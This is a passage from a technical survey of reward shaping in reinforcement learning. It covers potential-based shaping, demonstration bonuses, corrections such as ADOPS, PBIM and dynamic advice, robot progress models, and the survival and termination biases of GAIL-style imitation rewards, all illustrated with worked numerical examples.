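Suppose two routes lead from the same state to the same final state, one directly and one by a detour. A potential-based reward with Φ = 0 in the final state gives both routes the same discounted shaping total. Suppose instead that F gives the detour a total that is larger by Δ. If the task reward R makes the direct route better by Δ/2, then the detour is better by Δ/2 under R + F. When F is a bonus of b on the first step of the detour and zero elsewhere, Δ equals b, so any positive bonus, however small, changes which route is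 best in some task.

The converse assumes that the bonus's designer could face any environment and any task. It doesn't mean that every such bonus does harm in every task, and the abstract of the 1999 paper includes an exception for cases where "further assumptions are made" about the environment. Someone designing a bonus for a robot arm can make many assumptions, since the arm can't jump from one pose to any other and the task reward is fixed.

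The original proof assumes that any state might follow any other. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends the result to environments where the designer knows which states can follow which, provided that the available actions meet a further condition. Potential-based rewards are still the only additions that are safe for every task reward in such an environment, so a designer who wants to use another bonus also needs to know something about the task reward.

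### Why a fixed demonstration bonus is not potential-based

Take a demonstration that reaches the ball in 10 steps, with a bonus of b on each of the nine steps before the last. Suppose that these bonuses came from some potential, with Φ equal to 0 at the ball. The last step carries no bonus, so Φ must also be 0 just before it. The preceding step earns b, so Φ must be −b one state earlier. Continuing back to the start gives

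Φ(s₀) = −b(1 + γ + … + γ⁸)

which is about −8.65b at γ = 0.99. So far there is no contradiction, because a potential can always be found for a single route that never crosses itself. But now add an undemonstrated route from the same start to the same ball, with no bonus on any of its steps. Working backwards along that route gives Φ(s₀) = 0. The start has only one potential, so both results can hold only if b is 0.

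With a potential-based reward, if the demonstrated route collects a discounted shaping total of 8.65b, every other route from the same start must also collect 8.65b, including routes that fail. A potential can change when the agent receives shaping reward during an episode, but it can't give a larger total for following the demonstration, which is what a fixed demonstration bonus is meant to do.

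The bonus that SACR2 and STIR2 give to successful episodes can't be written as a difference in potential for another reason as well. The same transition can receive b in one episode and 0 in another, but a function of its two states can give it only one value. Bujalance and Moutarde also conclude that their bonus can't be written this way, because it depends on the time step.

### A demonstrated route against a shortcut

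The size of the bonus needed to change the best policy depends on who can earn it. Suppose R is 100, γ is 0.99, and the agent chooses between two routes that share no steps. The demonstrated route has nine steps before the final one, and the shortcut has three. Under the task reward alone, the demonstrated route is worth 100 × 0.99⁹ = 91.35 and the shortcut is worth 100 × 0.99³ = 97.03.

Suppose that only the demonstrated route carries the bonus. Its nine bonuses have a discounted total of 8.65b, and it wins if

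91.35 + 8.65b > 97.03

which means b > 0.66. At b = 0.6 the demonstrated route is worth 96.5 and the shortcut stays ahead. At b = 0.7 the demonstrated route is worth 97.4 and overtakes it.

SACR2's rule of thumb, b ≈ R/(N − 1), gives a bonus of 11.1 here, about 17 times the threshold. Without relabelling, and with demonstrations making up a tenth of the sampled copies, label bias reduces the effective bonus to 1.1, which is still above the threshold. In the earlier example with a 50-step demonstration, the effective bonus fell below the threshold because the rule gives longer demonstrations a smaller bonus per step.

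For a demonstrated route with m steps before the last and an unpaid shortcut with k, the threshold is

b = (1 − γ)R × (γᵏ − γᵐ) / (1 − γᵐ)

The fraction is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if the shortcut succeeds on its first step. A bonus above (1 − γ)R, which is 1 in this example, therefore makes the demonstrated route better than any shortcut that receives no bonus, however short. Delaying the final reward of 100 by one step multiplies it by 0.99, which reduces it by 1, and a bonus of more than 1 per step makes up for that loss.

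Now suppose that every successful episode earns the bonus on its last L steps before the final one, as in STIR2. The shortcut collects bonuses too, but it has fewer steps on which to collect them. A route with m steps before the last, where m is at most L, has a discounted return of

G(m) = γᵐR + b(1 + γ + … + γᵐ⁻¹)

Adding one more step delays the final reward and brings in one more bonus. The return changes by

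G(m + 1) − G(m) = γᵐ[b − (1 − γ)R]

The sign depends only on the bracket, so an extra step pays whenever b is greater than (1 − γ)R. Once a route has L paid steps, any further step only delays everything that follows, and the return falls by 1%. With a window of L = 10, the returns are:

| Steps before the last | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97.0 | 98.5 | 100.0 | 103.0 | 126.7 |
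| 9 | 91.4 | 95.7 | 100.0 | 108.6 | 177.8 |
| 10 | 90.4 | 95.2 | 100.0 | 109.6 | 186.1 |
| 15 | 86.0 | 90.6 | 95.1 | 104.2 | 176.9 |

At b = 0.5, the shortcut is still the best route. At b = 1, all route lengths up to 10 give the same return. At b = 2, the best length is exactly 10, so an agent that has learned the shortcut gets a higher return by delaying for seven steps before it touches the ball. Under Bujalance and Moutarde's limit on the bonus, b·L ≤ R, b can be as high as 10 here, ten times the threshold of b = 1.

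The harm in this example is moderate. The agent still succeeds every time, but its task return drops from 97.0 to 90.4. Measuring only the success rate would miss this drop. The threshold depends strongly on the discount factor. It is 5 at γ = 0.95 and 0.1 at γ = 0.999. Without discounting it is 0, so any positive bonus makes the agent prefer longer routes, up to L.

The damage is much worse if the bonus doesn't depend on success. For example, if the agent receives a bonus b for every step it spends near a demonstrated state, its best policy may be never to finish the task. Collecting b forever is worth b/(1 − γ), which is more than the reward R for immediate success if b > (1 − γ)R, the same threshold as before. Learned imitation rewards can create the same problem.

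### When a bonus does no harm

Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the exact condition for a bonus to preserve the best policies in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*. In every state, the actions with the highest Q-value under R must be the same as those with the highest Q-value under R + F. Potential-based rewards meet this condition by shifting the Q-values of all actions in a state equally, but the shifts need not be equal. A worse action can earn more bonus than the best one, as long as the extra bonus is smaller than the task reward it gives up. Forbes and colleagues prove that every non-trivial environment has shaping rewards that preserve the best policies but are not potential-based.

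In the route example, the demonstrated route earns 5.68 less task reward than the shortcut. A bonus of 0.5 on each of its nine steps adds only 4.3, so the shortcut remains the best choice. If the shortcut saved just one step, the difference would be only 0.92, and any b above 0.11, including 0.5, would make the demonstrated route the best choice even though it earns less task reward. Whether a bonus is safe therefore depends on the task, and checking this requires the Q-values that the agent has yet to learn.

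A demonstration bonus should be safest when the demonstration is optimal, since it then adds to the advantage of the route that was already best. A bonus given only for optimal actions is often harmless, but there are two exceptions.

An action can be optimal in a state that the agent should never have entered. If no quicker way to the ball opens up later on the demonstrated route, only the first step is a mistake. After that step, each of the eight steps before the last is the best one available. Giving the bonus only for those eight steps raises the threshold from 0.66 to 0.74 but changes nothing else.

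An agent may also be able to collect the same bonus repeatedly. Suppose the demonstration is the best route, and the agent can undo a step that gives a bonus and then take it again. Each repetition delays the agent by two steps and adds another b. Just before the agent reaches the ball, repeating the step becomes worthwhile if b is greater than about 2. The agent then goes back and forth next to the ball, even though it receives bonuses only for optimal actions.

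Both exceptions disappear if, from every state, the best policy collects at least as large a discounted total of bonuses as any other behaviour. The best policy then maximises both R and F, and therefore their sum. In a task that never ends, giving a bonus of b for every optimal action in every state meets this condition, because the best policy collects b on every step, the most possible. In a task that ends on success, finishing also stops the bonuses, which gives the agent a reason to delay.

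A bonus can break strict policy invariance without hurting task performance. If two routes to the ball are equally short and only one carries a small bonus, the other is no longer optimal under R + F, but the agent still does as well as possible on the task. A designer who cares only about task reward can accept this, even though strict invariance requires tied policies to stay tied.

Forbes and colleagues turn their condition into a method, ADOPS, that corrects a shaping reward during training. It compares the critic's estimates of future task reward and future shaping reward, and changes the shaping reward only where that reward would otherwise make a worse action look best or a best action look worse. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, with a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, ADOPS did better than the plain bonus, while earlier methods that preserve the best policy did not. The guarantee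 that ADOPS preserves the best policy applies to an ideal version that knows the true optimal values. A real critic can be badly wrong early in training, when a demonstration bonus has the most influence.

### An arbitrary bonus disguised as a potential

Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) proposed dynamic potential-based advice to try to convert any bonus automatically into one that doesn't change the best policy. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) showed in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that the method can still change the best policy.

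The method uses a potential Φ(s, a) that depends on the action as well as the state. The agent learns this potential as if it were a Q-value, with the advice as a negative reward. Once learning has settled, the potential satisfies

Φ(s, a) = −advice(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

where a′ is the next action. Rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = advice(s, a). The left-hand side is the shaping reward, so the agent ends up receiving the original advice, unchanged, as a bonus.

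This is consistent with the policy invariance theorem because, as Bahrpeyma points out, the classical guarantee covers potentials that stay fixed during training, and this one changes. The potential also shifts the Q-values of different actions in the same state by different amounts. An agent can undo the shift by adding Φ(s, a) back before it compares actions. This correction is needed even if the potential starts at 0, because it is no longer 0 by the end of training. Harutyunyan and colleagues had believed the correction was unnecessary in that case.

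The original experiments didn't reveal the flaw because they tested only good advice. In one, the agent had to cross a grid from the top left corner to the bottom right, and the advice was a reward of 1 for every move right or down. Behboudian and colleagues reproduced the faster learning on this task. They then derived a correction that restores the guarantee, but found that good advice no longer sped up learning once it was applied.

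## Potential functions built from demonstrations

Under the policy invariance theorem, a designer can choose any potential, including one built from demonstrations. If Φ is high in states the demonstrator visited, the shaping reward draws the agent there early in training without making the demonstrated route more valuable overall. The designer still has to use a few demonstrations to assign a potential to every state, including states the demonstrator never reached.

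### Similarity to the nearest demonstrated step

Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration through Shaping*, based the potential on how closely a state and action resemble something the demonstrator did:

Φ(s, a) = max exp(−½ (s − s_d)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − s_d))

The maximum is over all demonstrated states s_d in which the demonstrator took action a. If the demonstrator never took that action, Φ is 0. Brys and colleagues rescale each state variable to between 0 and 1 and set Σ to a constant σ times the identity matrix, which reduces the expression to exp(−d²/2σ), where d is the distance to the nearest matching state. The potential is therefore 1 on a demonstrated step and falls towards 0 as d grows.

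The constant σ controls how far a demonstration's influence reaches. With σ = 0.2, a state that differs from a demonstrated one by a tenth of the range in one variable has a potential of 0.98. If it differs by half the range, the potential is still 0.54.

Brys and colleagues tried two ways of using this potential. One gives the agent a shaping reward, γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the next action. The other sets the agent's initial Q-values to Φ, which makes it favour demonstrated actions from the first step.

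Brys and colleagues first tested their method on Cart Pole, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced. The demonstrator was a trained, nearly optimal agent that made 5% of its moves at random. Demonstrations ranged from 1 to 4,096 steps. They set σ to 0.2, started the Q-values at Φ and also added the shaping reward. They compared the result with plain reinforcement learning and with HAT, an earlier method that fits a decision tree to the demonstrations and gives the tree's recommended actions a higher starting Q-value.

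With a 128-step demonstration, shaping learned much faster than plain reinforcement learning, while HAT did worse than shaping because its decision tree had too little data. With the longest demonstrations, HAT did better than shaping. Brys and colleagues explain that the decision tree smooths out the demonstrator's random moves, whereas their potential uses each step separately. The maximum in the formula makes the potential more sensitive to random moves, since a single one creates a peak of 1, as high as the peak from a hundred good moves.

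The second test used a version of Super Mario Bros in which the agent earns points for collecting coins and finishing the level and loses points for getting hurt. Each demonstration was a single run. The agent's state was four yes-or-no variables and the position of the nearest enemy. With σ at 0.5, a state that differs from a demonstrated one only in one yes-or-no variable has a potential of 0.37. This time Brys and colleagues used the potential only to set the starting Q-values, because adding the shaping reward made the results worse.

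They used four demonstrators: a poorly trained agent that averaged 962 points, a hand-written program that always moved right (1,250), a human player (1,924) and a nearly optimal agent (2,619). With every demonstrator, their method did at least as well as the alternatives, both during training and after 1,000 episodes. The human scored more than the hand-written program but played less consistently. The decision tree fitted to the human's moves was the worst of the four trees, but the human's run was still useful as a potential function.

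### Demonstrated states as moving goals

Some demonstrations record only states. A video of a person doing a task, for example, doesn't contain the commands a robot would need. Wang, Warnell and Stone (2023), in *D-Shape*, designed a method that needs only one such recording. At time step t, the agent observes its own state s and a goal g, which is the state the demonstrator reached at step t + 1. The potential is minus the distance between them:

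Φ(s, g) = −d(s, g)

The goal advances with every step. Suppose the agent starts level with the demonstrator on a grid, one square from its goal, and there is no discounting. If it moves to that square, the next goal is again one square away, so the shaping reward is −1 − (−1) = 0. If it stands still, the next goal is two squares away and the shaping reward is −1. If it later catches up, it receives a total shaping reward of +1 for doing so, which cancels the earlier penalty.

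The agent observes the goal as part of its state, so Φ depends only on this enlarged state and the original theorem applies. Wang and colleagues also prove that an optimal policy for the enlarged problem is optimal for the original task, whichever training goal it receives.

D-Shape adds hindsight relabelling, which stores extra copies of each transition, replaces their goals with states the agent reached, and recalculates the shaping reward. This gives the agent many examples of reaching a goal, even in episodes where it never got near the demonstration. The copies don't cause label bias because their goals differ from the original transition's as well as their rewards.

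Wang and colleagues tested D-Shape on square grids with sides of 10, 20 and 30. The agent starts in one corner and loses 1 point per step until it reaches the opposite corner or 500 steps have passed. One of the four demonstrations was optimal, and the other three ended 2, 4 or 6 squares from the goal (4, 8 or 12 on the largest grid). Over 30 training runs, D-Shape reached the optimal score with each demonstration. With the optimal one, it learned faster than both plain Q-learning and a version of Brys and colleagues' potential that ignored actions.

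The closest competing method added a bonus of −c times the distance to the next demonstrated state. Because this bonus depends on the distance rather than the change in distance, it isn't guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. With c = 1, the method still reached the optimal score with every demonstration, though more slowly than D-Shape. With c = 25, it failed to reach the optimum.

A rough calculation for the smallest grid shows why the weight c had to be so large. Suppose a demonstration stops 6 squares short of the goal after 12 steps, and its last state remains the target. An agent that waits there until time runs out loses 488 points. An agent that walks on to the real goal loses 6 points for the steps and c × (1 + 2 + … + 6) = 21c for the growing distance from the target. Waiting is therefore better only when c exceeds about 23. With a shorter time limit, waiting would become better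 at a much smaller weight.

The trained D-Shape agent still showed the influence of its demonstration. On an empty grid, it mostly followed the demonstrator's route along the bottom and right edges. This preference did not lengthen its path, because all routes that only go up and right are equally short. The grids also suited the method, because the distance to an optimal demonstrator's next state behaves much like the distance to the goal, which is close to an ideal potential. When Wang and colleagues removed parts of the method, they found that the shaping reward accounted for much of the improvement and relabelling for the rest. Showing the agent the demonstrated states without either of these did not help.

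### Potentials from generative models

Distances are less useful when a state has many variables with complicated relationships. In *Shaping Rewards for Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Demonstrations using Generative Models*, Wu, Mozifian and Shkurti (2020) instead train a neural network on the demonstrated states and actions and use its output as the potential. They tried two kinds of network.

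The first is a normalizing flow, which learns a probability density p(s, a) by transforming a simple bell-shaped distribution through a series of reversible steps. The potential is

Φ(s, a) = c log(p(s, a) + ε)

where c sets the scale and the small constant ε prevents the logarithm from going to minus infinity. The second is a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which a generator produces imitation data and a discriminator learns to give real data a higher score. Here the potential is c times the discriminator's score. The flow worked with about 30 variables but would be very slow on images, for which Wu and colleagues expect the GAN to be more practical.

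They tested both the flow and GAN potentials on a simulated robot arm that had to insert a peg into a hole or move an object to a target. The agent's reward was −1 per step until it succeeded. TD3, a successor to DDPG, never found the goal without demonstrations, and behaviour cloning worked only from some starting positions. TD3 learned both tasks with the flow potential and succeeded in four out of five runs with the GAN potential.

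Wu and colleagues then used deliberately poor demonstrations in a simpler, two-dimensional peg task. The demonstrator lifted the peg much too high, and some of the poor actions occurred in states that the best route passes through. Agents with either potential still found the best policy. An agent with a behaviour cloning loss learned a worse policy when that loss was weighted too heavily relative to the task reward.

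On a real arm, the GAN potential produced a good insertion policy in about 200 episodes, while plain TD3 failed. Performance then fell for a while because, according to Wu and colleagues, the agent began to hit the holder while trying to shorten its path to the bottom of the hole. An agent should leave the demonstrated path when a shorter one exists, but on a physical robot the attempt can cause damaging collisions.

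### Why action-dependent potentials need a correction

Wu and colleagues' actor learns to maximise the critic's Q-value plus Φ, instead of the Q-value alone. The extra term is necessary because their potential depends on the action. If Q is the true Q-value for the task and Q′ is the one the agent learns with shaping, then

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a)

A potential over state-action pairs, unlike one over states alone, lowers the Q-values of some actions in a state more than others. To rank the actions correctly, the agent must add the potential back and choose the action with the highest Q′(s, a) + Φ(s, a).

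Suppose the demonstrated action has a true Q-value of 10 and the alternative has a true Q-value of 9.5. The potential is 1 for the demonstrated action and 0 for the alternative.

| Action | True Q | Φ | Learned Q′ | Q′ + Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | 10 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Other | 9.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

An agent that chooses actions using only Q′ picks the other action, so a potential meant to attract the agent to the demonstration steers it away instead.

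The timing of the shaping reward explains this odd result. The reward for one transition is γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), so the agent receives the positive term for a demonstrated action a′ one step before it takes that action. When the agent compares actions in s′, it has already received this term, so the Q-value of a′ includes the later deduction of Φ(s′, a′) but not the positive term.

Leaving out the correction makes the agent choose the wrong action when the demonstrated action is better than the alternative by less than the difference in their potentials. In the reaching task, with a reward of 100 and γ at 0.99, a route that is one step longer is worth at most 1 less, so a potential of 1 on the demonstrated action is enough to make the agent choose the longer route. When the demonstrated action is worse than the alternative, leaving out the correction does no harm, because it only pushes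 the agent further towards the better action.

Brys and colleagues wrote that potential-based shaping guarantees that suboptimal demonstrations would not compromise optimality. They don't mention adding Φ back. Whether their claim is right depends on which of their two designs is used.

The agent in the Mario experiment received no shaping reward. Instead, its Q-values started at Φ, which Wiewiora showed is equivalent to shaping with the correction included, so the claim is sound for this design.

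In Cart Pole, the Q-values started at Φ and the agent also received the shaping reward. The starting values favour demonstrated actions at first. As learning replaces them, the Q-values approach the true ones minus Φ, so an agent that chooses by Q-values alone becomes biased against the demonstrated actions. The guarantee doesn't cover this design unless the agent corrects for the bias by adding Φ back to the Q-values when it chooses actions. The good scores in Cart Pole are consistent with this bias, because the potential never exceeds 1 and can only change the choice between actions whose true values differ by less than 1.

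Adding Φ back is simple in a game with a few actions, but on a robot arm the actor must search a continuous range of actions for the highest Q′ + Φ. Wu and colleagues warn that a potential with sharp peaks around the demonstrations can trap this search at a local maximum. The critic must also learn a dip in Q′ to match every peak in Φ. Any error in a dip leaves part of the potential in the actor's objective, which biases the policy until the critic improves.

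### The error in dynamic potential-based advice

Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed dynamic potential-based advice to convert any bonus by learning an action-dependent potential, with the negative of the bonus as its reward. They knew about the correction, which adds a potential back, but they added back the wrong one.

Write Φₜ for the potential as it stands at time step t of training. The shaping reward at that step is

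γΦₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) − Φₜ(sₜ, aₜ)

The discounted shaping rewards from step t onwards sum to −Φₜ(sₜ, aₜ), because all the other terms cancel. The correction is therefore the current potential, Φₜ. Harutyunyan and colleagues used the initial potential, Φ₀, and concluded that an agent could skip the correction if Φ started at 0. Behboudian and colleagues point out that Φ₀ is correct only for the first state and action of training. An agent that skips the correction therefore pursues the original bonus as well as the task reward.

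Behboudian and colleagues demonstrated the failure on a two-by-two grid with a discount factor of 0.3. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, and a deliberately bad adviser gave 1 for every move away from the goal. An agent next to the goal can enter it and receive 1, or it can keep stepping away and coming back forever, which is worth 1 + 0.3² + 0.3⁴ + …, or about 1.10. Never finishing is therefore the better policy under the combined reward. The agent with the original method failed to learn the best route, and more random exploration didn't help, as expected with objective bias. With the current potential added back, the agent learned the best route despite the bad advice.

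On the same small grid, however, an agent using the corrected method learned more slowly with good advice, which rewarded moves towards the goal, than with no advice. Behboudian and colleagues attribute this to a delay in updating the Q-values. Good advice makes the potential more and more negative, but each Q-value reflects the potential at its last update. Suppose the potential was −0.2 when the agent last updated the Q-value of a recommended action, and has since fallen to −0.9. The Q-value still includes an advantage of 0.2 for that action, but the correction now subtracts 0.9. The action therefore looks 0.7 worse than it is, and the agent avoids it.

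Once both sets of values have converged, the correction fully cancels the advice. Any benefit would have to come earlier, when the delay hinders the agent. Behboudian and colleagues responded with a different method, PIES, which biases the agent's choices and gradually removes the bias.

The error had already spread to work on demonstrations. In *Learning from Demonstration for Shaping through Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Suay, Brys and colleagues (2016) used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour, then used that function in two ways. The static version uses it directly as a potential over states, so the policy invariance theorem applies. The dynamic version feeds it as advice into Harutyunyan and colleagues' method, and Suay and colleagues wrote that this also preserved the best policy.

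In the maze experiment, both versions sped up learning, but neither version's final performance differed significantly from that of plain learning. Total reward over training was about −152,000 for plain learning, −94,000 for the static version and −114,000 for the dynamic one. The static version did far worse than plain learning in the first episode (−7,973 against −3,730) but then overtook it. These results can't confirm the invariance claim for the dynamic version, because the flaw wouldn't show if the inferred reward agreed with the task.

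### Paying a bonus and taking it back

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) presents a more direct way to convert a bonus into a potential-based one. The method, PBIM, adds the bonus to the reward as usual, then subtracts the whole amount on the last step of the episode. The subtraction is adjusted for discounting, so the net discounted bonus is 0 however the agent behaves.

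If the 50-step demonstrated route from earlier earns a bonus of 1 on each of the 49 steps before success, the bonuses are worth 39 at the start of the episode. To cancel them, the method has to deduct 39/0.99⁴⁹, or about 64, on the last step. The agent then receives 36 instead of 100 for touching the ball, and the route is worth 61, as it was under the task reward alone. The 20-step direct route is still worth 83, so it is the better choice again.

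The guarantee requires that a bonus never depend on what the agent does later. A bonus for being near a demonstrated state meets this condition. SACR2 and STIR2 violate it because they give bonuses for steps that turned out to lead to success.

Large deductions at the end can also mislead an agent during training. At a bonus of 2 per step, roughly what SACR2's rule gives for this route, the deduction is 127, so touching the ball gives a reward of −27. Failed episodes also end with a deduction, but the agent has to learn that before it has a reason to finish. Forbes and colleagues therefore also tried a normalised version that first subtracts the average bonus, making the expected deduction 0.

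A more general method in the same paper, Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), can take each bonus back sooner, for instance 1 or 10 steps after giving it. Forbes and colleagues compared the methods on a small grid where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, with a bonus for visiting unfamiliar positions. In one of the harder settings, learning without the bonus failed, and the unconverted bonus led to episodes of about 60 steps because the agent delayed reaching the goal to collect more of it. Normalised PBIM reduced this to 52 steps, and GRM with a 10-step delay reduced it to 37. PBIM without normalisation failed completely. All the converted bonuses leave the best policy unchanged, so the results differ because some are easier to learn with than others.

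Long episodes are a bigger problem for PBIM. With γ at 0.99, cancelling a first-step bonus at the end of a 100-step episode takes a deduction 2.7 times as large as the bonus. For a 1,000-step episode, the factor is about 23,000. When Forbes and colleagues tried PBIM on Montezuma's Revenge for their 2025 paper on ADOPS, the agent never scored a point, which they blame on these very large deductions. GRM worked best there with a one-step delay, but still scored less than the unconverted bonus.

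ADOPS avoids these deductions. The best variant of ADOPS phases in the adjustment to the bonus, from none at the start of training to full strength at the end, because the critic's early estimates are unreliable. It was the only version that did significantly better than the unconverted bonus. All these experiments used exploration bonuses, so they don't show how well the methods work with demonstration bonuses.

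### Progress models for robots

Several robot systems from 2026 use demonstrations to train a progress model, which estimates from camera images how much of the task the robot has completed, on a scale from 0 to 1. A designer can reward the agent at each step for its level of progress, or only for changes in that level.

The difference is large. The table shows the total shaping reward for four kinds of behaviour under three reward rules, assuming that progress rises by 0.2 per step, an unfinished episode lasts 20 steps and there is no discounting. The last rule gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent sets a new record for progress.

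| Behaviour | Level | Change | 1 per new record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes in 5 steps | 3.0 | 1.0 | 5 |
| Reaches 0.8, then waits | 14.8 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Reaches 0.8, then alternates between 0.6 and 0.8 | 13.2 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Reaches 0.8, then drops the object and stays at 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 4 |

An agent rewarded for its level of progress collects almost five times as much bonus by waiting near the end as by finishing. Only a large enough task reward can outweigh that difference. Rewarding the change in progress instead removes the incentive to wait. This is a potential-based reward with progress as the potential. If the designer also sets the potential to 0 at the end of every episode, all four totals in that column become 0.

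In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) reward the agent for changes in progress. Their system, FLORA, learns a progress function from five demonstrations. It tracks points on the gripper and the objects, which makes it less sensitive to camera angle and colour. A language model then writes short programs that calculate progress from how these points move, and an optimiser tunes the numbers in each program. The system favours programs whose output rises steadily over the demonstrations and correctly identifies the stage of the task.

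The last row of the table shows what Xu and colleagues see as a weakness of rewarding changes in potential. An agent that lifts an object and drops it at the end gets the same total reward as one that never touched it. They call this potential collapse and argue that it prevents the agent from learning from partial success. To fix it, they define a series of milestones, record the highest one the agent has reached as part of the state, and add a second potential that depends on that record. The agent then keeps the credit for lifting the object even if it drops it.

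Xu and colleagues prove that the best policy stays the same, but their proof assumes the task never ends. Real episodes end, which brings back the problem Grześ identified. If the milestone potential returns to 0 on the last step, the totals are again equal for the agent that dropped the object and the one that did nothing. If it doesn't, the leftover amount depends on what the agent did and could change which policy is best. Equal totals are acceptable in themselves, since both agents failed and earned no task reward. The milestones can still help by changing when the agent receives the credit.

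On a real arm, FLORA's agents opened a box and inserted a peg in all 20 attempts at each task after 20 minutes of training. Agents trained with ReWiND, a reward model trained on a large collection of robot data, opened the box in 8 of 20 attempts and inserted the peg in 5 of 20. Agents given only a success signal failed every attempt at both tasks. After an hour of training, FLORA's agents also unscrewed a light bulb in 9 of 20 attempts, while agents trained with the other two rewards never did. The comparison replaces the entire reward model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding change.

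*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that needs one demonstration per task. The model compares the robot's last few camera frames with every short clip from the demonstration and uses the position of the best match to estimate progress. The agent receives 1 when this estimate exceeds its previous high and the match is good enough to trust, and 0 otherwise. The agent never loses reward for going backwards, so this isn't a true potential-based reward.

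For comparison, Yang and colleagues used the same model to reward the agent at every step for how closely its frames matched the demonstration. This did worse across nine simulated tasks. They also tested removing the requirement for a trustworthy match. In one pair of attempts at folding cloth, the failed attempt received half as much reward as the successful one with the requirement, and almost twice as much without it. On a real two-armed robot, after 30 practice attempts at handing over an object, the agent trained with their proposed reward succeeded 14 times out of 30, compared with 5 for an agent rewarded only for success.

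Because a record can only rise, an agent can't collect this reward forever by going back and forth. But the rule favours the demonstrator's pace. If the demonstration has 40 clips, an agent that passes through them one at a time can earn 40. An agent that works twice as fast, skipping every other clip, earns only 20, because it gets 1 for each new record however large the advance. Yang and colleagues add a task reward for success, which can make up for this if it is large enough. If each advance were instead rewarded by the fraction of the demonstration it covers, both agents would earn a total of 1.

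## Learned imitation rewards combined with the task reward

An imitation reward, unlike a progress model, measures how closely the agent's behaviour resembles the demonstrations, including the demonstrator's mistakes. A designer who adds one to the task reward must choose whether it is positive or negative and how much to weight it, and either choice can change which policy is best.

### Turning a classifier into a reward

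Most imitation rewards come from a discriminator, a neural network that takes a state and an action and outputs D, the estimated probability that the pair came from the demonstrator. The best-known method is GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. It repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
2. Train the discriminator to make log D high on demonstrated steps and log(1 − D) high on the agent's steps.
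3. Give each of the agent's steps a reward that rises with D.
4. Update the policy using these rewards.

With equal amounts of demonstrated and agent data, a perfectly trained discriminator outputs D = 1/(1 + x), the same as SQIL's effective reward, where x is again how common a step is in the agent's data relative to the demonstrations. GAIL and its successors take logarithms of D, in one of three ways:

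| How common the step is in the agent's data | D | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth as common | 0.91 | 2.40 | −0.10 | 2.30 |
| Equally common | 0.50 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| Ten times as common | 0.09 | 0.10 | −2.40 | −2.30 |

All three rewards rank the steps in the same order, but the first is always positive, the second is always negative, and the third can be either.

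GAIL needs up to 25 million steps of practice on standard simulated tasks. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) cuts this by a factor of about 10 on average by training from a replay buffer. The method, DAC, avoids label bias by recalculating the reward from the latest discriminator each time it draws a transition.

### How a positive reward makes a loop worthwhile

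An always-positive imitation reward encourages the agent to delay finishing, just as a fixed bonus on every step does, because rewards after the end of an episode count as 0. Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate this with a task that has two ordinary states, 1 and 2, and a goal. The demonstrator moves from 1 to 2 and then to the goal. An agent could delay finishing by going from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal.

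Half of the demonstrator's moves are from 1 to 2 and half are from 2 to the goal. For the looping agent, the shares are a half and a quarter, and the remaining quarter is the move back. The ideal discriminator therefore outputs 0.5 for the move from 1 to 2, 2/3 for the move to the goal, and 0 for the move back. With the reward −log(1 − D), these moves earn 0.301, 0.477 and 0. At γ = 0.99, the returns are:

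demonstrated route: 0.301 + 0.99 × 0.477 = 0.77

loop: 0.301 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.301 + 0.99³ × 0.477 = 1.06

The agent earns a higher return by looping than by following the demonstrated route. These rewards use base-10 logarithms. Natural logarithms multiply every reward by 2.3, which gives returns of 1.78 for the demonstrated route and 2.44 for the loop, so looping is still better. The demonstrated route would be better only if the reward for moving from 1 to 2 were less than about 2% of the reward for reaching the goal, and here it is 63%. With these rewards, the demonstrated route is better only if γ is below about 0.73, much lower than designers normally choose.

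Retraining the discriminator doesn't fix this. Suppose the agent copies the demonstrator perfectly, so that D is 0.5 for both demonstrated moves and each earns 0.69. The agent's return is then 1.38. Adding one loop would raise it to 2.05, even if the move back earns nothing, so the reward still favors departing from the demonstration.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call this survival bias. They consider an idealised discriminator that gives a reward of R for every demonstrated action and 0 for any other. One step before the goal, the agent can finish and receive R, or alternate forever between a wrong action and a demonstrated one. With discount factor γ, alternating gives a return of γR/(1 − γ²), which exceeds R for any γ above 0.618 and is about 50R at γ = 0.99.

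Survival bias can also make an imitation method look better than it is. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forwards, and the episode ends if it falls. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with one that always output 0.5, so the imitation reward became a constant positive reward for every step the robot stayed upright. Without any demonstrations, the agent scored around 1,000, which was about a third of the expert's score and more than behaviour cloning achieved.

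### How a negative reward favours ending early

With log D, the reward is negative at every step, so the agent gets a higher return by ending the episode sooner. This helps when completing the task is the only way to end an episode. When an episode can end in other ways, it causes what Jena and colleagues call termination bias, an incentive to end the episode even without completing the task.

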